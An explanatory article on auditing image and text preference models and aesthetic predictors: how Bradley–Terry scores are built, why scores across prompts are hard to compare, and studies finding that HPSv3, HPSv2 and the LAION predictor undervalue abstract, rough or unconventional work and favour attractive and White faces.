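# Testing preference models on museum art, experimental literature and prize-winning unusual code

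## What a preference score means and how the audit works

A preference model, also called a reward model, is trained on people's comparisons of outputs. It takes in a request and an answer, or a caption and a picture, and returns a score meant to track how much people would like the answer or picture. Developers of chatbots and image generators rely on these scores in place of human ratings because training produces more outputs than any team of people could rate.

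How well a preference model judges unusual work is an open question. Lay raters, who have no special training in art, literature or programming, supply most preference data, and they mostly compare ordinary AI outputs. One way to test this is to score works that experts have selected but that look unlike the training data, and check whether the scores are low. Examples include abstract paintings in museums, experimental prose and prize-winning programs written to be unreadable. If the scores are low, a generator trained to raise them will tend to move away from work of that kind. No single study appears to have run this audit on all three kinds of work.

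### From human choices to one number

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the basic method. The researchers collected several summaries for each of many Reddit posts, showed people two at a time and asked which was better. They trained a network to predict those choices, then used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces an output, receives a number for it and is adjusted to produce outputs that score higher.

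OpenAI extended the method to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine responses to the same request, which gave six to 36 pairs per ranking. To build the scorer, the team removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, from a version of GPT-3 and trained the rest to output one number.

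Image preference models follow the same pattern, with a caption in place of the request. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, gathered 1.17 million comparisons between pictures that share a caption. Some came from choices that users of the image generator Midjourney had already made. For the rest, between nine and nineteen people judged each pair, and each of them first had to agree with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. From these pairs, the team trained only on those where confidence in the raters' verdict exceeded 95 percent, which gives cleaner labels. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that this filter throws away disagreement, where unconventional taste would show up.

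Developers use a preference model's scores for reinforcement learning, for filtering training data, and for best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). Depending on the use, the system learns to avoid a low-scoring output, never trains on it, or never shows it to anyone.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

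The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x,a) for the score of output a under prompt x, where the prompt is the request or caption in whose light the model scores the output. Then

P(a preferred to b given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,a) − r(x,b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A lead of one point gives 73 percent, a lead of two gives 88 and a lead of three gives 95. Training looks for weights that make the human choices probable, which means making the following loss small on average:

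loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected given x) = log(1 + exp(r(x,rejected) − r(x,chosen)))

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen output two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if the scores are reversed. Ma and colleagues use a variant in which the network outputs a bell curve for each score instead of a single value, to reduce the effect of rater errors, but the probability still depends only on the difference between the two scores.

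That dependence on differences matters a great deal for an audit. Take two invented prompts, each with one pair of pictures.

| Prompt | Score of chosen picture | Score of rejected picture | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harbour at sunset | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.13 |
| A harbour in Cubist style | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.13 |
| The same Cubist pair, with 10 added to both | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0.13 |

With the original scores, the better sunset scores higher than both Cubist pictures. Adding 10 to every score under the Cubist prompt puts even the rejected Cubist picture seven points above the better sunset, but leaves the loss unchanged. No rater compared a sunset with a Cubist harbour, so the data give no reason to prefer either set of scores.

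*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains the general proof. If the score is offset by any quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt alone, the factor exp(f(x)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the preference probability and cancels. A companion result shows that both versions of the score lead to the same best policy in reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model, so later training does not reveal the offset either. The scale as a whole also has no natural zero, so OpenAI's team had to pick one, and shifted the scores so that example answers written by the contractors averaged zero.

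If an auditor scores a Picasso under one caption and a stock photograph under another, part or all of the difference in scores could be an offset that training never determined.

### What scores under different prompts still carry

In practice the offsets are unlikely to be arbitrary, because the same network scores every prompt. What it has learned about vague answers or blurred pictures under one prompt will affect its scores under others.

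Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much information the prompt offsets in preference scores carry. They pooled four responses to each of 378 prompts, with a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4 for each response. For each of six preference models, they kept the 30 percent of responses with the highest scores, regardless of prompt. The selected responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model, against 2.83 for a random selection. To remove the offsets, the researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. This did not change the rankings within any prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. If the offsets were pure noise, removing them should not have lowered the ratings. Three of the six models had been trained only on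 pairwise choices, where the formula leaves the offset free, and their average ratings fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points.

Absolute ratings in the training data fix the offsets directly. If a model trained to reproduce ratings of 3 and 1 does so perfectly, adding 10 to both scores produces a squared error of 100 on each. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models that differed only in whether the loss tied each prompt's average score to its average rating, and tying them improved selection across prompts by roughly 0.1 points. Developers could also ask raters to compare outputs from different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason against this and argues that such comparisons can improve the labels, since the differences in quality tend to be larger.

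In the same experiments, the average human rating on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, hardly varied from prompt to prompt, but differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the models' scores. The models were scoring responses to some prompts higher on average than responses to others, without any basis in human judgement. Score differences across prompts are therefore some evidence about a model's behaviour, but differences between responses to the same prompt are much better evidence.

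### Other models that score works

Not all studies of how AI systems score art and writing use preference models, and a low score means different things depending on which system gave it.

An aesthetic predictor is a model trained on numerical ratings to predict how attractive an image is, usually without a prompt. The most influential example is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, from the non-profit group LAION. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced its training data to 428,632 images with ratings from 1 to 10. About 60 percent came from an online photography contest whose members voted on entries to themed challenges. Those votes rank entries within a theme and can't be compared across themes, and entries on themes such as fear generally drew lower votes. The predictor's maker averaged the votes and left out the themes. The offset problem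 therefore remains even without a prompt, because the offset is in the ratings themselves.

A quality filter is a classifier that decides which texts are good enough to train a language model on. Its developers typically supply examples of writing they want more of, along with ordinary web text, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. "Quality" then means resemblance to the chosen examples. This training does not require anyone to say which of two texts they prefer.

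A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to rate or compare outputs. It needs no training on preference data, and the prompt can specify the standard, such as originality or formal daring. In 2025, Malik and colleagues tested judges and preference models on the same benchmark. The best preference model scored 84.1 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5 percent.

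Papers draw the boundary between reward models and judges differently. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, count judges as a kind of reward model. They also include implicit reward models, which are language models that developers train directly on comparisons, so that the probabilities they assign to words also serve as scores. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of creative writing, distinguishes the usual preference models, which output a single number, from those that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and treats judges without special training as a third group. A result for one of these types should not be treated as a result for the others.

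### Why ordinary tests say little about unusual work

Developers usually test a preference model on human choices that they kept out of training, counting how often the model gives the higher score to the output that people chose. HPSv3 does so 76.9 percent of the time on its own test set. OpenAI's team also tested its reward models on choices by contractors who had contributed no training data, and accuracy fell only from 72.4 to 69.6 percent.

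That is reassuring about new raters but not about new kinds of output, because the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. Work is out-of-distribution for a model if it is unlike the examples the model was trained on, so that training never checked how the model behaves on it. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measure this by training a preference model on one dataset, then testing it on a held-out part of that dataset and on other datasets with the same general aim, such as helpfulness, but different prompts, response styles and labelling rules. They mainly study strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels. The plainest version fell about 1 percentage point short of its reference ceiling on the original dataset and 6.4 points short on the others. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 points of that larger shortfall, and most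 of it remained even for models trained on the original labels.

The accuracy of image models can drop further. In tests by Ma and colleagues, an earlier preference model named MPS matched human choices 83.5 percent of the time on one dataset and 64.3 percent on its successor, which adds newer generators and high-quality photographs. Some of that drop reflects harder pairs, since HPSv3, which was trained on the newer data, also did worse there (76.9 percent against 85.4). But both datasets are full of AI images made from captions, so they surely differ less from each other than either does from a Cubist painting.

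Averages can also hide failures on unusual work. If one test pair in a hundred involves such work, a model that gets all of those pairs wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, warns that high accuracy on held-out choices can coexist with systematic failure on some prompts or for a minority of raters. Most benchmarks also assume one standard of quality for everybody. Zhou and Li instead built prompts that each call for a particular style, so that only one of four competent responses fits. The best of 24 models chose that response 49.27 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, even though the styles were conventional ones such as terse, formal or casual.

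### The audit, step by step

The auditor first chooses an expert-curated collection, meaning works selected by people with recognised standing in the field. The premise is that these experts have established the works' value independently of the model, though whether selection can establish value is disputed. Curators select museum art, while critics, publishers and prize juries select experimental literature. Unusual code comes from the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose judges reward working programs that are ingeniously hard to read. Works in these collections tend to lack the polish, plainness or legibility that a lay rater might expect.

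The auditor then chooses a comparison set, the works against which to measure the curated works' scores. A score can't be interpreted without one because the scale has no natural zero. HPSv3 gives Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, which is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, such as the 10 to 15 that glossy AI images can reach. The choice of comparison set also determines what the audit tests. The auditor can use other works from the same museum to find which kinds of approved art a model ranks higher, or AI images to find whether the score would reward a generator trained on it for abandoning museum art altogether.

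The auditor then fixes the prompt, ideally using the same one for both works, as Guo and colleagues did. They generated one picture from an ordinary caption and another from a caption rewritten to include a conventionally undesirable effect, such as poor lighting or smudged detail, then scored both under the rewritten caption. HPSv3 gave the better-fitting picture the higher score in only 38.1 percent of pairs, which is worse than chance and can't be explained by a per-prompt offset. The prompt's wording also matters, since a Cubist face may look like a mistake under "a portrait of a woman" but fits a caption that names the style. Scoring the work under both captions shows how much of a low score comes from the caption.

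Scoring is the easy part of the audit. The auditor runs every work through the model, or preferably several models, and counts how often a curated work scores higher than the work it is compared with.

A gap could also come from confounds, which are differences between the two groups of works other than the one under study. The model receives a photograph of a museum painting, perhaps with glare or a frame. An old novel has old spelling, and a contest program may have no comments. *Beyond Correctness* controls for some of these differences in prose by pairing texts of similar length that have no factual or grammatical errors. The captions could also be too hard for a scoring model. Guo and colleagues gave the same picture pairs to BLIP, a model that matches images with text and has no preference training, and it chose correctly 96.5 percent of the time. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation,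 though it does not prove that HPSv3 processes the captions equally well.

The auditor should also check that the works are out-of-distribution. Guo and colleagues point out that real photographs are not out-of-distribution for HPSv3, because its training data include them. But Ma and colleagues chose those photographs by scoring a larger set with an aesthetic predictor and keeping the top tenth in each category. A crisp landscape is therefore well inside HPSv3's range, but a deliberately grainy street scene may not be.

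A gap that survives all these checks may mean that the model behaves erratically on work absent from its training data. It may also mean that the model correctly predicts that lay people would dislike work that experts value. Guo and colleagues read their own results in the second way. They attribute the low scores to models doing what their developers trained them to do, not to technical failure, and they object to that goal. To tell the two explanations apart, an auditor would have to show lay raters the same works, under the same prompt, and ask them to choose.

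## An image preference model scores ten thousand paintings

For the audit of paintings, Guo and colleagues took about 10,000 works from LAPIS, a research dataset that runs from the Renaissance to Minimalism. They captioned each work with a vision-language model, which reads pictures as well as text, then used HPSv3 to score each painting under its caption. The average score was 5.86. Ma and colleagues had published averages for eleven image generators in August 2025. Nine of the generators averaged more than 8, and the paintings would come tenth in a combined list of twelve.

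Some individual works scored far lower. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in a conference poster that HPSv3 gave Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, compared with 5.23 for *The Scream*. They also list scores of −4.28, −3.21 and −1.25 for a landscape, a still life and a portrait from LAPIS. Polished AI pictures typically score 10 to 15. The researchers conclude that HPSv3 penalises works that depart from mainstream taste.

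The ranking against generators is the weakest part of Guo and colleagues' case because it compares scores from different prompts. The generators' averages come from 12,000 benchmark prompts, and the paintings' average comes from captions of paintings, so the difference in prompts could explain some of the gap. The exact rank is also unreliable. Guo and colleagues place the paintings just above the generator HunyuanDiT, but HunyuanDiT's published average is 8.19, which puts the paintings below it and above Stable Diffusion 3, at 5.31. On the benchmark's art prompts alone, Stable Diffusion 3 averages 5.98, which would move the paintings down to eleventh. A fairer test would give each painting's caption to a generator and score both pictures under that caption.

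Abstract art is unlikely to explain the whole result. About a third of LAPIS is abstract. If the figurative paintings averaged 10, like the output of a good generator, the abstract ones would have to average about −3 for the overall average to be 5.86. More probably, HPSv3 gives many figurative paintings modest scores too.

### Who chose the paintings, and who liked them

LAPIS is only loosely expert-curated. Maerten, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew the 11,723 images in *LAPIS* from WikiArt, an online archive that galleries and museums help to build. They kept seven genres, such as portraits and landscapes, sampled styles roughly in proportion to the archive, and gave priority to sharp files with balanced proportions. Art historians helped correct the style labels and sorted the styles by how abstract they are, but the images were not chosen for artistic merit. The average of 5.86 is therefore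 for a broad sample of art history that includes minor works, rather than for a canon.

LAPIS includes aesthetic ratings from 552 people recruited online, who scored works from 0 to 100. Each work received an average of 24 ratings. The four abstract styles, which include Minimalism and Abstract Expressionism, had the lowest median ratings, and figurative styles such as Realism had some of the highest. Every work with a low average was abstract, and every work with a high average was figurative. The researchers split the raters into two halves by their interest in art and the number of works they recognised. The less experienced half consistently rated abstract works lower, and this pattern was weaker in the other half.

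Comparing these ratings with HPSv3's scores would help show whether the low scores reflect lay taste. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

The closest evidence is in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026), which reports people's ratings of about 5,000 AI images, nearly 2,000 of them made from LAPIS prompts. On test images, HPSv3's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with people's average ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The LAION predictor's correlation was only 0.15. HPSv3 therefore tracks average taste moderately well on recent AI pictures, some of them painterly, but whether it does so on real paintings is still unknown. LAPIS raters saw only art, so their ratings can't show whether they would prefer a given painting to a glossy AI picture.

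An average also hides much disagreement about paintings. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) leaves 62 percent of the variance in LAPIS ratings in a residual, which it attributes largely to individual differences. Some of those differences are very stable. When the analysis split the works into halves and measured how much more each person liked abstract than figurative art in each half, the two measurements correlated at 0.96. A model that gives each painting one score cannot represent the people who reliably prefer abstraction.

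### What HPSv3 learned from

*Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on AI models for robots and other physical systems, still uses HPSv3 to measure human preference. HPSv3's training set contains about 1.5 million pairs. About 650,000 come from new comparisons, and most of the rest come from older preference datasets and choices by Midjourney users.

The dataset built for HPSv3 contains few real paintings. Of its 1.08 million images, 57,759 are high-quality real images, which Ma and colleagues drew from a collection they describe as mostly photographs. They first considered selecting these images with the open-source aesthetic predictor, but it strongly favoured oil paintings, so they trained a replacement on 20,000 newly annotated images to remove that bias.

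Paintings are partly out-of-distribution for HPSv3. Art is one of the benchmark's twelve prompt categories, and Midjourney users often ask for painterly styles, so the training data includes many AI imitations of paintings, but probably few photographs of real canvases. It also includes tens of thousands of pictures from weak early generators such as GLIDE and VQ-Diffusion, which often produced smeared textures and warped faces. Raters presumably rejected most of those in favour of newer generators' work. A model trained on such choices could learn to give low scores to smears and distortions, including those Munch intended. This is a guess, but if it is right, a painting could score low even though people like it.

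The raters also differed somewhat from the general public. Twenty professional artists set the raters' entry test by judging 600 pairs, with 80 percent agreement. This ties the raters' taste to artists' taste, but only for the kinds of pictures in those pairs. Raters were instructed to weigh fine detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as how well a picture matched the text. About 89 percent of them were between 18 and 40. Ma and colleagues report average answering times of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds for two sample questions, which is little time for a work that people appreciate more after a longer look.

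The near-unanimity requirement that Guo and colleagues object to probably affects abstract pictures most. LAPIS raters disagreed slightly more about abstract works than about figurative ones. If the same holds for AI pictures, a filter that keeps only confident verdicts will drop a larger share of the comparisons that involve abstract pictures.

### Rough photographs against clean pictures

Guo and colleagues' test on photographs avoids the problem of mixed prompts. They started from AVA, a set of photography-contest entries. Taylor and colleagues found that AVA also supplied most of the ratings used to train the LAION predictor. Guo and colleagues used a language model to search AVA for effects such as motion blur, grain and extreme exposure, then used a second model to select the 2,928 photographs in which the effect looked deliberate.

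The second model also wrote two captions for each photograph, one describing the content and the rough style and the other describing only the content. An image generator turned the content-only caption into a clean picture. The researchers then scored both images against the caption that included the rough style.

HPSv3 gave the clean picture 5.90 points more on average. In the plain Bradley–Terry formula, that lead means a 99.7 percent chance that a rater would prefer the clean picture. The gap was 13.2 points for the analog degradation class and around 8 for both intentional blur and extreme exposure.

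This is much stronger evidence than the ranking of paintings, but the two pictures differ in more than roughness. One is a contest photograph from a dataset published in 2012 and the other is newly generated, so camera, file compression and the general look of AI images also vary. The gap was smaller when both pictures came from generators, which the researchers attribute to the polish that AI pictures keep even when they are meant to be rough. They report that the gap remained large for rough pictures by Nano Banana and GPT-Image, two generators whose output lacks that polish, so the use of real photographs can't explain all of the gap.

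Correctness in the test also depends on the caption, but a rater might not judge by it. Someone following HPSv3's instructions, which emphasize fine detail, could well choose the clean picture despite the caption. A partial check would need no new raters, because each photograph in AVA has about 210 votes from contest members. It would test whether HPSv3's scores fall furthest for the rough photographs that those members disliked.

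### Pairs of generated pictures

Guo and colleagues' third test, the one in which HPSv3 did worse than chance, used pairs of generated pictures. A language model wrote the captions that asked for rough effects by adding two to four faults listed in rating guidelines to each of 300 captions of everyday scenes. A large vision-language model then judged whether the rough picture or the ordinary one fitted the rewritten caption better. Its judgments agreed well with human ones, with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

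The researchers then checked how often each scoring model gave the better-fitting picture the higher score. They included CLIP as well as the matching model BLIP. Neither has preference training, but older preference models build on one or the other.

| Model | Preference training | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% | 0.972 | 0.888 |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% | 0.954 | 0.810 |
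| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% | 0.919 | 0.713 |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5% | 0.910 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% | 0.854 | 0.709 |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% | 0.827 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% | 0.711 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% | 0.541 | 0.385 |

F1 combines how often the model is right when it picks the rough picture with how often it picks the rough picture when that is the right answer. The score depends on how common that answer is. CLIP's accuracy and F1 together imply that the rough picture was right in roughly nine pairs out of ten, or more. A rule that always picks the rough picture would then reach an accuracy of 90 percent and an F1 of 0.95, beating every preference model in the table.

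AUROC measures how often a model leans more towards the rough picture in a pair where that picture is right than in a pair where the ordinary picture is right. A rule that always picks the same kind of picture scores 0.5, as does random guessing. By this measure, MPS and HPSv2.1 are close to guessing, though their F1 values don't show it, and HPSv3 is worse than guessing. The figures are somewhat noisy because the ordinary picture was right in so few pairs.

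BLIP's accuracy and F1 could both be correct only if the rough picture were right in at most about two-thirds of the pairs, which contradicts CLIP's figures. Either one of BLIP's numbers is wrong or BLIP was tested on different pairs from CLIP. CLIP's result supports the same conclusion and doesn't have this problem.

The matching models' success proves less than Guo and colleagues suggest. It shows that the captions fit the pictures, but not that HPSv3 could match them, because HPSv3 builds on a different network, Qwen2-VL. The natural control would be Qwen2-VL before preference training, which they did not test. The argument works better for preference models that started from CLIP, such as HPSv2.1. CLIP itself does well on these pairs, so the ability to match captions to pictures probably weakened during preference training.

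BLIP gave the paintings and their captions an average match score of 0.996, which fell to 0.086 when the researchers shuffled the captions. This drop doesn't show that BLIP understands Cubism, because a shuffled caption may be obviously wrong, such as one that describes a harbour when the painting is a portrait. Scoring each painting with HPSv3 under both its own caption and a shuffled one would show directly whether HPSv3 responds to the content of the captions.

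Each new version of HPS does worse on rough pictures but better at predicting raters' choices. On the test set built for HPSv3, the first HPS matched human choices 63.8 percent of the time, HPSv2 65.3 percent and HPSv3 76.9 percent. Greater accuracy does not always come with lower scores for rough pictures, however. PickScore matched human choices about as often as HPSv2, at 65.6 percent, yet it did far better than HPSv2.1 on the rough pictures.

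Differences in what the models reward may explain this. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used nine scoring models to train systems that fill in missing parts of images. They found that HPSv2 favours bright light, rich detail and vivid colours, while PickScore tends to favour the opposite. A low score from one preference model is therefore weak evidence about preference models in general.

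In a smaller experiment, Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people, then edited only the expression to make each person sad, angry or afraid. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher than the happy one in 44 percent of cases for sadness, 32 percent for fear and 19 percent for anger. BLIP's figures were 95, 79 and 96 percent. Unfamiliar content and complicated captions are unlikely to explain HPSv3's results, because the paired pictures were nearly identical and the prompts were simple.

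### Generators trained on the scores

A biased score matters most when developers train a generator to raise it. Developers made DanceFlux by further training the image generator Flux Dev on scores from HPSv2.1 and CLIP. When Guo and colleagues gave DanceFlux captions that asked for rough effects, about 64 percent of its pictures fitted the request no better than the picture it had made from the ordinary caption.

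Under the ordinary caption, HPSv3 also scored DanceFlux's supposedly rough pictures only 1.1 points below its ordinary ones. The drop was 3.2 points for Flux Dev and 9.4 for Nano Banana, whose pictures did turn rough. HPSv3's own reliability is in question here, but a separate judge that rated lighting, colour and other dimensions one by one also found DanceFlux's pictures more conventional than Flux Dev's.

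DanceFlux also had trouble showing negative emotions. BLIP rated how clearly the faces in DanceFlux's pictures showed the requested emotion, averaging 0.61 for happiness, 0.36 for sadness, 0.33 for fear and 0.27 for anger. Flux Dev's averages were all close to 0.5. According to Guo and colleagues' poster, DanceFlux also softened prompts for socially critical pictures on subjects such as war and pollution. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's versions above those of a less polished generator, Flux Krea, in all 20 pairs.

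The effect varies across generators. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produced more conventional pictures after training on PickScore, but it met requests for rough effects about as often as before. Flux Krea followed such requests better than any other Flux model, even though its developers had tuned it too. This may be because they aimed at their own team's taste instead of an average, or because they started from an earlier version of Flux that had not been through aesthetic tuning. The comparison can't separate the two causes.

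These experiments also don't show what training on HPSv3 itself would do. In a supplement to their paper, Ma and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four preference models in turn. Based on sample pictures, they report that HPSv3 produced more natural colour and light than the others, and fewer of the meaningless ornaments and light effects that HPSv2 encouraged. Some of DanceFlux's gloss may therefore be specific to HPSv2.1, though a generator can produce natural-looking pictures and still ignore a request for blur.

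### Are the models doing what they were built to do?

Guo and colleagues argue that the models work as designed but that the design goal is the problem. Averaging many people's choices yields the taste of an imaginary typical person, and a generator trained on it follows that taste even when real users ask for something else. They add that users may then adapt to the polished default, an effect they call reversed alignment.

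Guo and colleagues also answer the objection that rough effects are technical flaws and that pleasing the majority is a sensible default. They argue that only one of the dimensions they tested, lack of clarity, could count as a flaw, and that photographers often use even that on purpose. Nano Banana and GPT-Image make both polished and rough pictures well, so serving unusual requests need not make ordinary pictures worse. This is a good reply to the claim that developers must choose between the two. It doesn't address the case for a pleasing default when users express no preference, a case they largely accept.

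Their reading is too generous to HPSv3 in one respect. Ma and colleagues present it as a measure of both how well a picture fits its prompt and how good it looks. A crisp picture fails the first criterion if the prompt asked for blur. The rating instructions do not specify how to weigh the two criteria, and raters probably saw few prompts in which the two conflicted. HPSv3's scores in such cases may therefore be extrapolations that no rater endorsed.

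Research on faces offers stronger evidence because it tests people as well as models. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces that they believed were AI-generated. Half the faces were real photographs of similar technical quality. Among these, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when they were asked to judge only image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

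The researchers then looked for the same bias in the models. They edited 100 portraits along 40 attributes, such as age, hair colour and attractiveness, and scored the 16,000 results under the caption "a photo of a face". For HPSv3, HPSv2.1, PickScore and MPS, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute, at 0.52 for HPSv3. Attractiveness did not have the strongest correlation for CLIP or the LAION predictor, neither of which was trained on preference comparisons. On real portraits, which have no editing errors, HPSv3's correlation was 0.35.

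This bias also affected generated pictures. The researchers asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The models do reproduce a human tendency here, but raters showed it even when they were instructed to do something else, so the result is probably not what anyone intended.

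Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, found a similar problem with race and gender. They scored sets of portraits that differed mainly in the race and gender of the person shown, using the same prompt for every portrait in a set. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even when the prompt was a word such as "dishonest". The researchers then took pictures of people who were not White, with prompts that did not mention race, and adjusted the pictures to raise their scores. Afterwards, an automatic classifier labelled 89.2 percent of the people as White when the pictures were adjusted with HPSv2, and 76.1 percent with ImageReward.

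CLIP, which has no preference training, produced the same shift in 36.2 percent of cases. Some of the bias therefore predates preference training, though HPSv2, which builds on CLIP, shows much more of it. The classifier was also a version of CLIP, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. Raising PickScore's score instead increased the share of sexualised pictures, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

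Mannering and colleagues show that developers can reduce such a bias after training. They estimated how much each face's attractiveness added to its score and subtracted that amount. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The method works only for traits that software can measure and that should not affect the score unless the prompt mentions them. Unconventional painting is harder to treat this way, because the same distortion can be a fault in one picture and intentional in another. Guo and colleagues propose instead that developers recruit more varied raters and let users set how strongly general taste shapes their pictures.

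## Two audits of the Metropolitan Museum's collection

HPSv3 gave paintings modest scores, but LAION's aesthetic predictor, an older and more widely used model that scores images without a prompt, puts many of them near the top of its range. Taylor and colleagues used it to score 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York (the Met) and 81,444 images from WikiArt, the online archive that also supplied LAPIS. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (Singh, Bhatia and Joshi, 2026), a separate audit of the Met, used CLIP to test whether works by women look less like "masterpieces" than works by men. Neither audit tested a preference model in the strict sense, but both have lessons for testing one.

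### What the predictor rates highly

The predictor's scores run from about 1 to 10, and Taylor and colleagues mainly compared images above and below 6.5. LAION released the web images scoring 6.5 or higher as a separate dataset, which other researchers use to fine-tune image generators. At least one team has measured a generator's quality by the share of its images that score above 6.5.

Only 177 of the Met's images reach it. The museum's departments differ widely, as a selection of them shows:

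| Department | Images | Median score | Reach 6 | Reach 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| Modern and Contemporary Art | 865 | 4.73 | 11 | 1 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
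| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Eleven of the 19 departments have no image at 6.5 or above. The first five departments in the table supply 97 percent of the images that reach 6. According to Taylor and colleagues, every image at 6.5 or above is by a Western or Japanese artist.

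The Met data include only 865 images from the modern and contemporary department, too few to show much about modern art. WikiArt fills that gap, since most of its artists worked between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s. On WikiArt, the predictor clearly scores recognisable scenes higher than abstract paintings. About 12 percent of cityscapes, 5 percent of portraits and 4 percent of landscapes reach 6.5, while none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reaches 6.

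In the ranking of artists, Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who painted French city scenes, come far above Picasso, Warhol and Dalí. 208 of 214 works by Cortès and 168 of 170 by Blanchard score at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of the 107 by Warhol or 479 by Dalí. The median score for Cortès is 7.09, and only two images from the whole Met reach 7, so at least half of his pictures outscore all but at most two of the museum's images.

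These two painters also inflate the result for cityscapes. If all their works are cityscapes, they account for 376 of the genre's 539 high-scoring works, and only 3.9 percent of cityscapes by other painters score at least 6.5, about the same share as for landscapes.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor would be better described as a measure of photorealism. That fits the low scores for abstract art, but not two of their other results. Impressionist works have a median score of 5.89 and Realist works 5.87, although visible brushwork makes the Impressionist works look much less like photographs. The Met's European paintings also outscore its photographs, though many of the photographs are old and may have faded. A preference for pleasant, recognisable scenes would explain the pattern better. In the researchers' random sample from all their datasets, each of the 27 images that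 scored 6.5 or above showed a landscape or other natural scene, a city or people.

The predictor's order also resembles lay taste in one respect. The people who rated LAPIS put abstract works last too.

### How the predictor was built

Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-AESTHETICS*, describes two versions of the predictor. The first learned from 5,000 ratings of AI-generated images. The second, which Taylor and colleagues audited, learned from far more ratings but works in the same simple way. CLIP first turns the image into 768 numbers, called an embedding, which together represent its content and style. The predictor then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

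score = b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈

Here e₁ to e₇₆₈ are CLIP's numbers for the image. Training sets the constant b and weights w₁ to w₇₆₈ so that the scores come close to human ratings, and leaves CLIP unchanged.

The predictor applies the same weights to every image, so if a change in one of CLIP's numbers adds half a point to a landscape's score, it also adds half a point to a Cubist still life's. The predictor can't lower a portrait photograph's score for a broken outline and raise a Picasso's for one unless CLIP's numbers already separate the two cases.

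Besides AVA's contest photographs, the second version was trained on two smaller collections. About 34 percent of its training images are AI-generated pictures from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, which 294 AI enthusiasts rated through a Discord bot. The 50 most active of them gave 87 percent of the ratings. Another 6 percent of the training images come from LAION-Logos, a set of images with lettering that 18 volunteers rated. A typical image in either collection had a single rating, far fewer than a photograph in AVA. In a later post on LAION's site, *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE*, Thoukydidis and hlky call the three datasets limited.

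Scores show what the predictor favours but not how it came to favour it, so Taylor and colleagues used trace ethnography, which draws on the records people left behind to reconstruct how they made something. They read the announcement, the code and the documentation of the datasets. An old message on LAION's Discord server also led them to an unlisted ten-minute video in which LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, explains the work.

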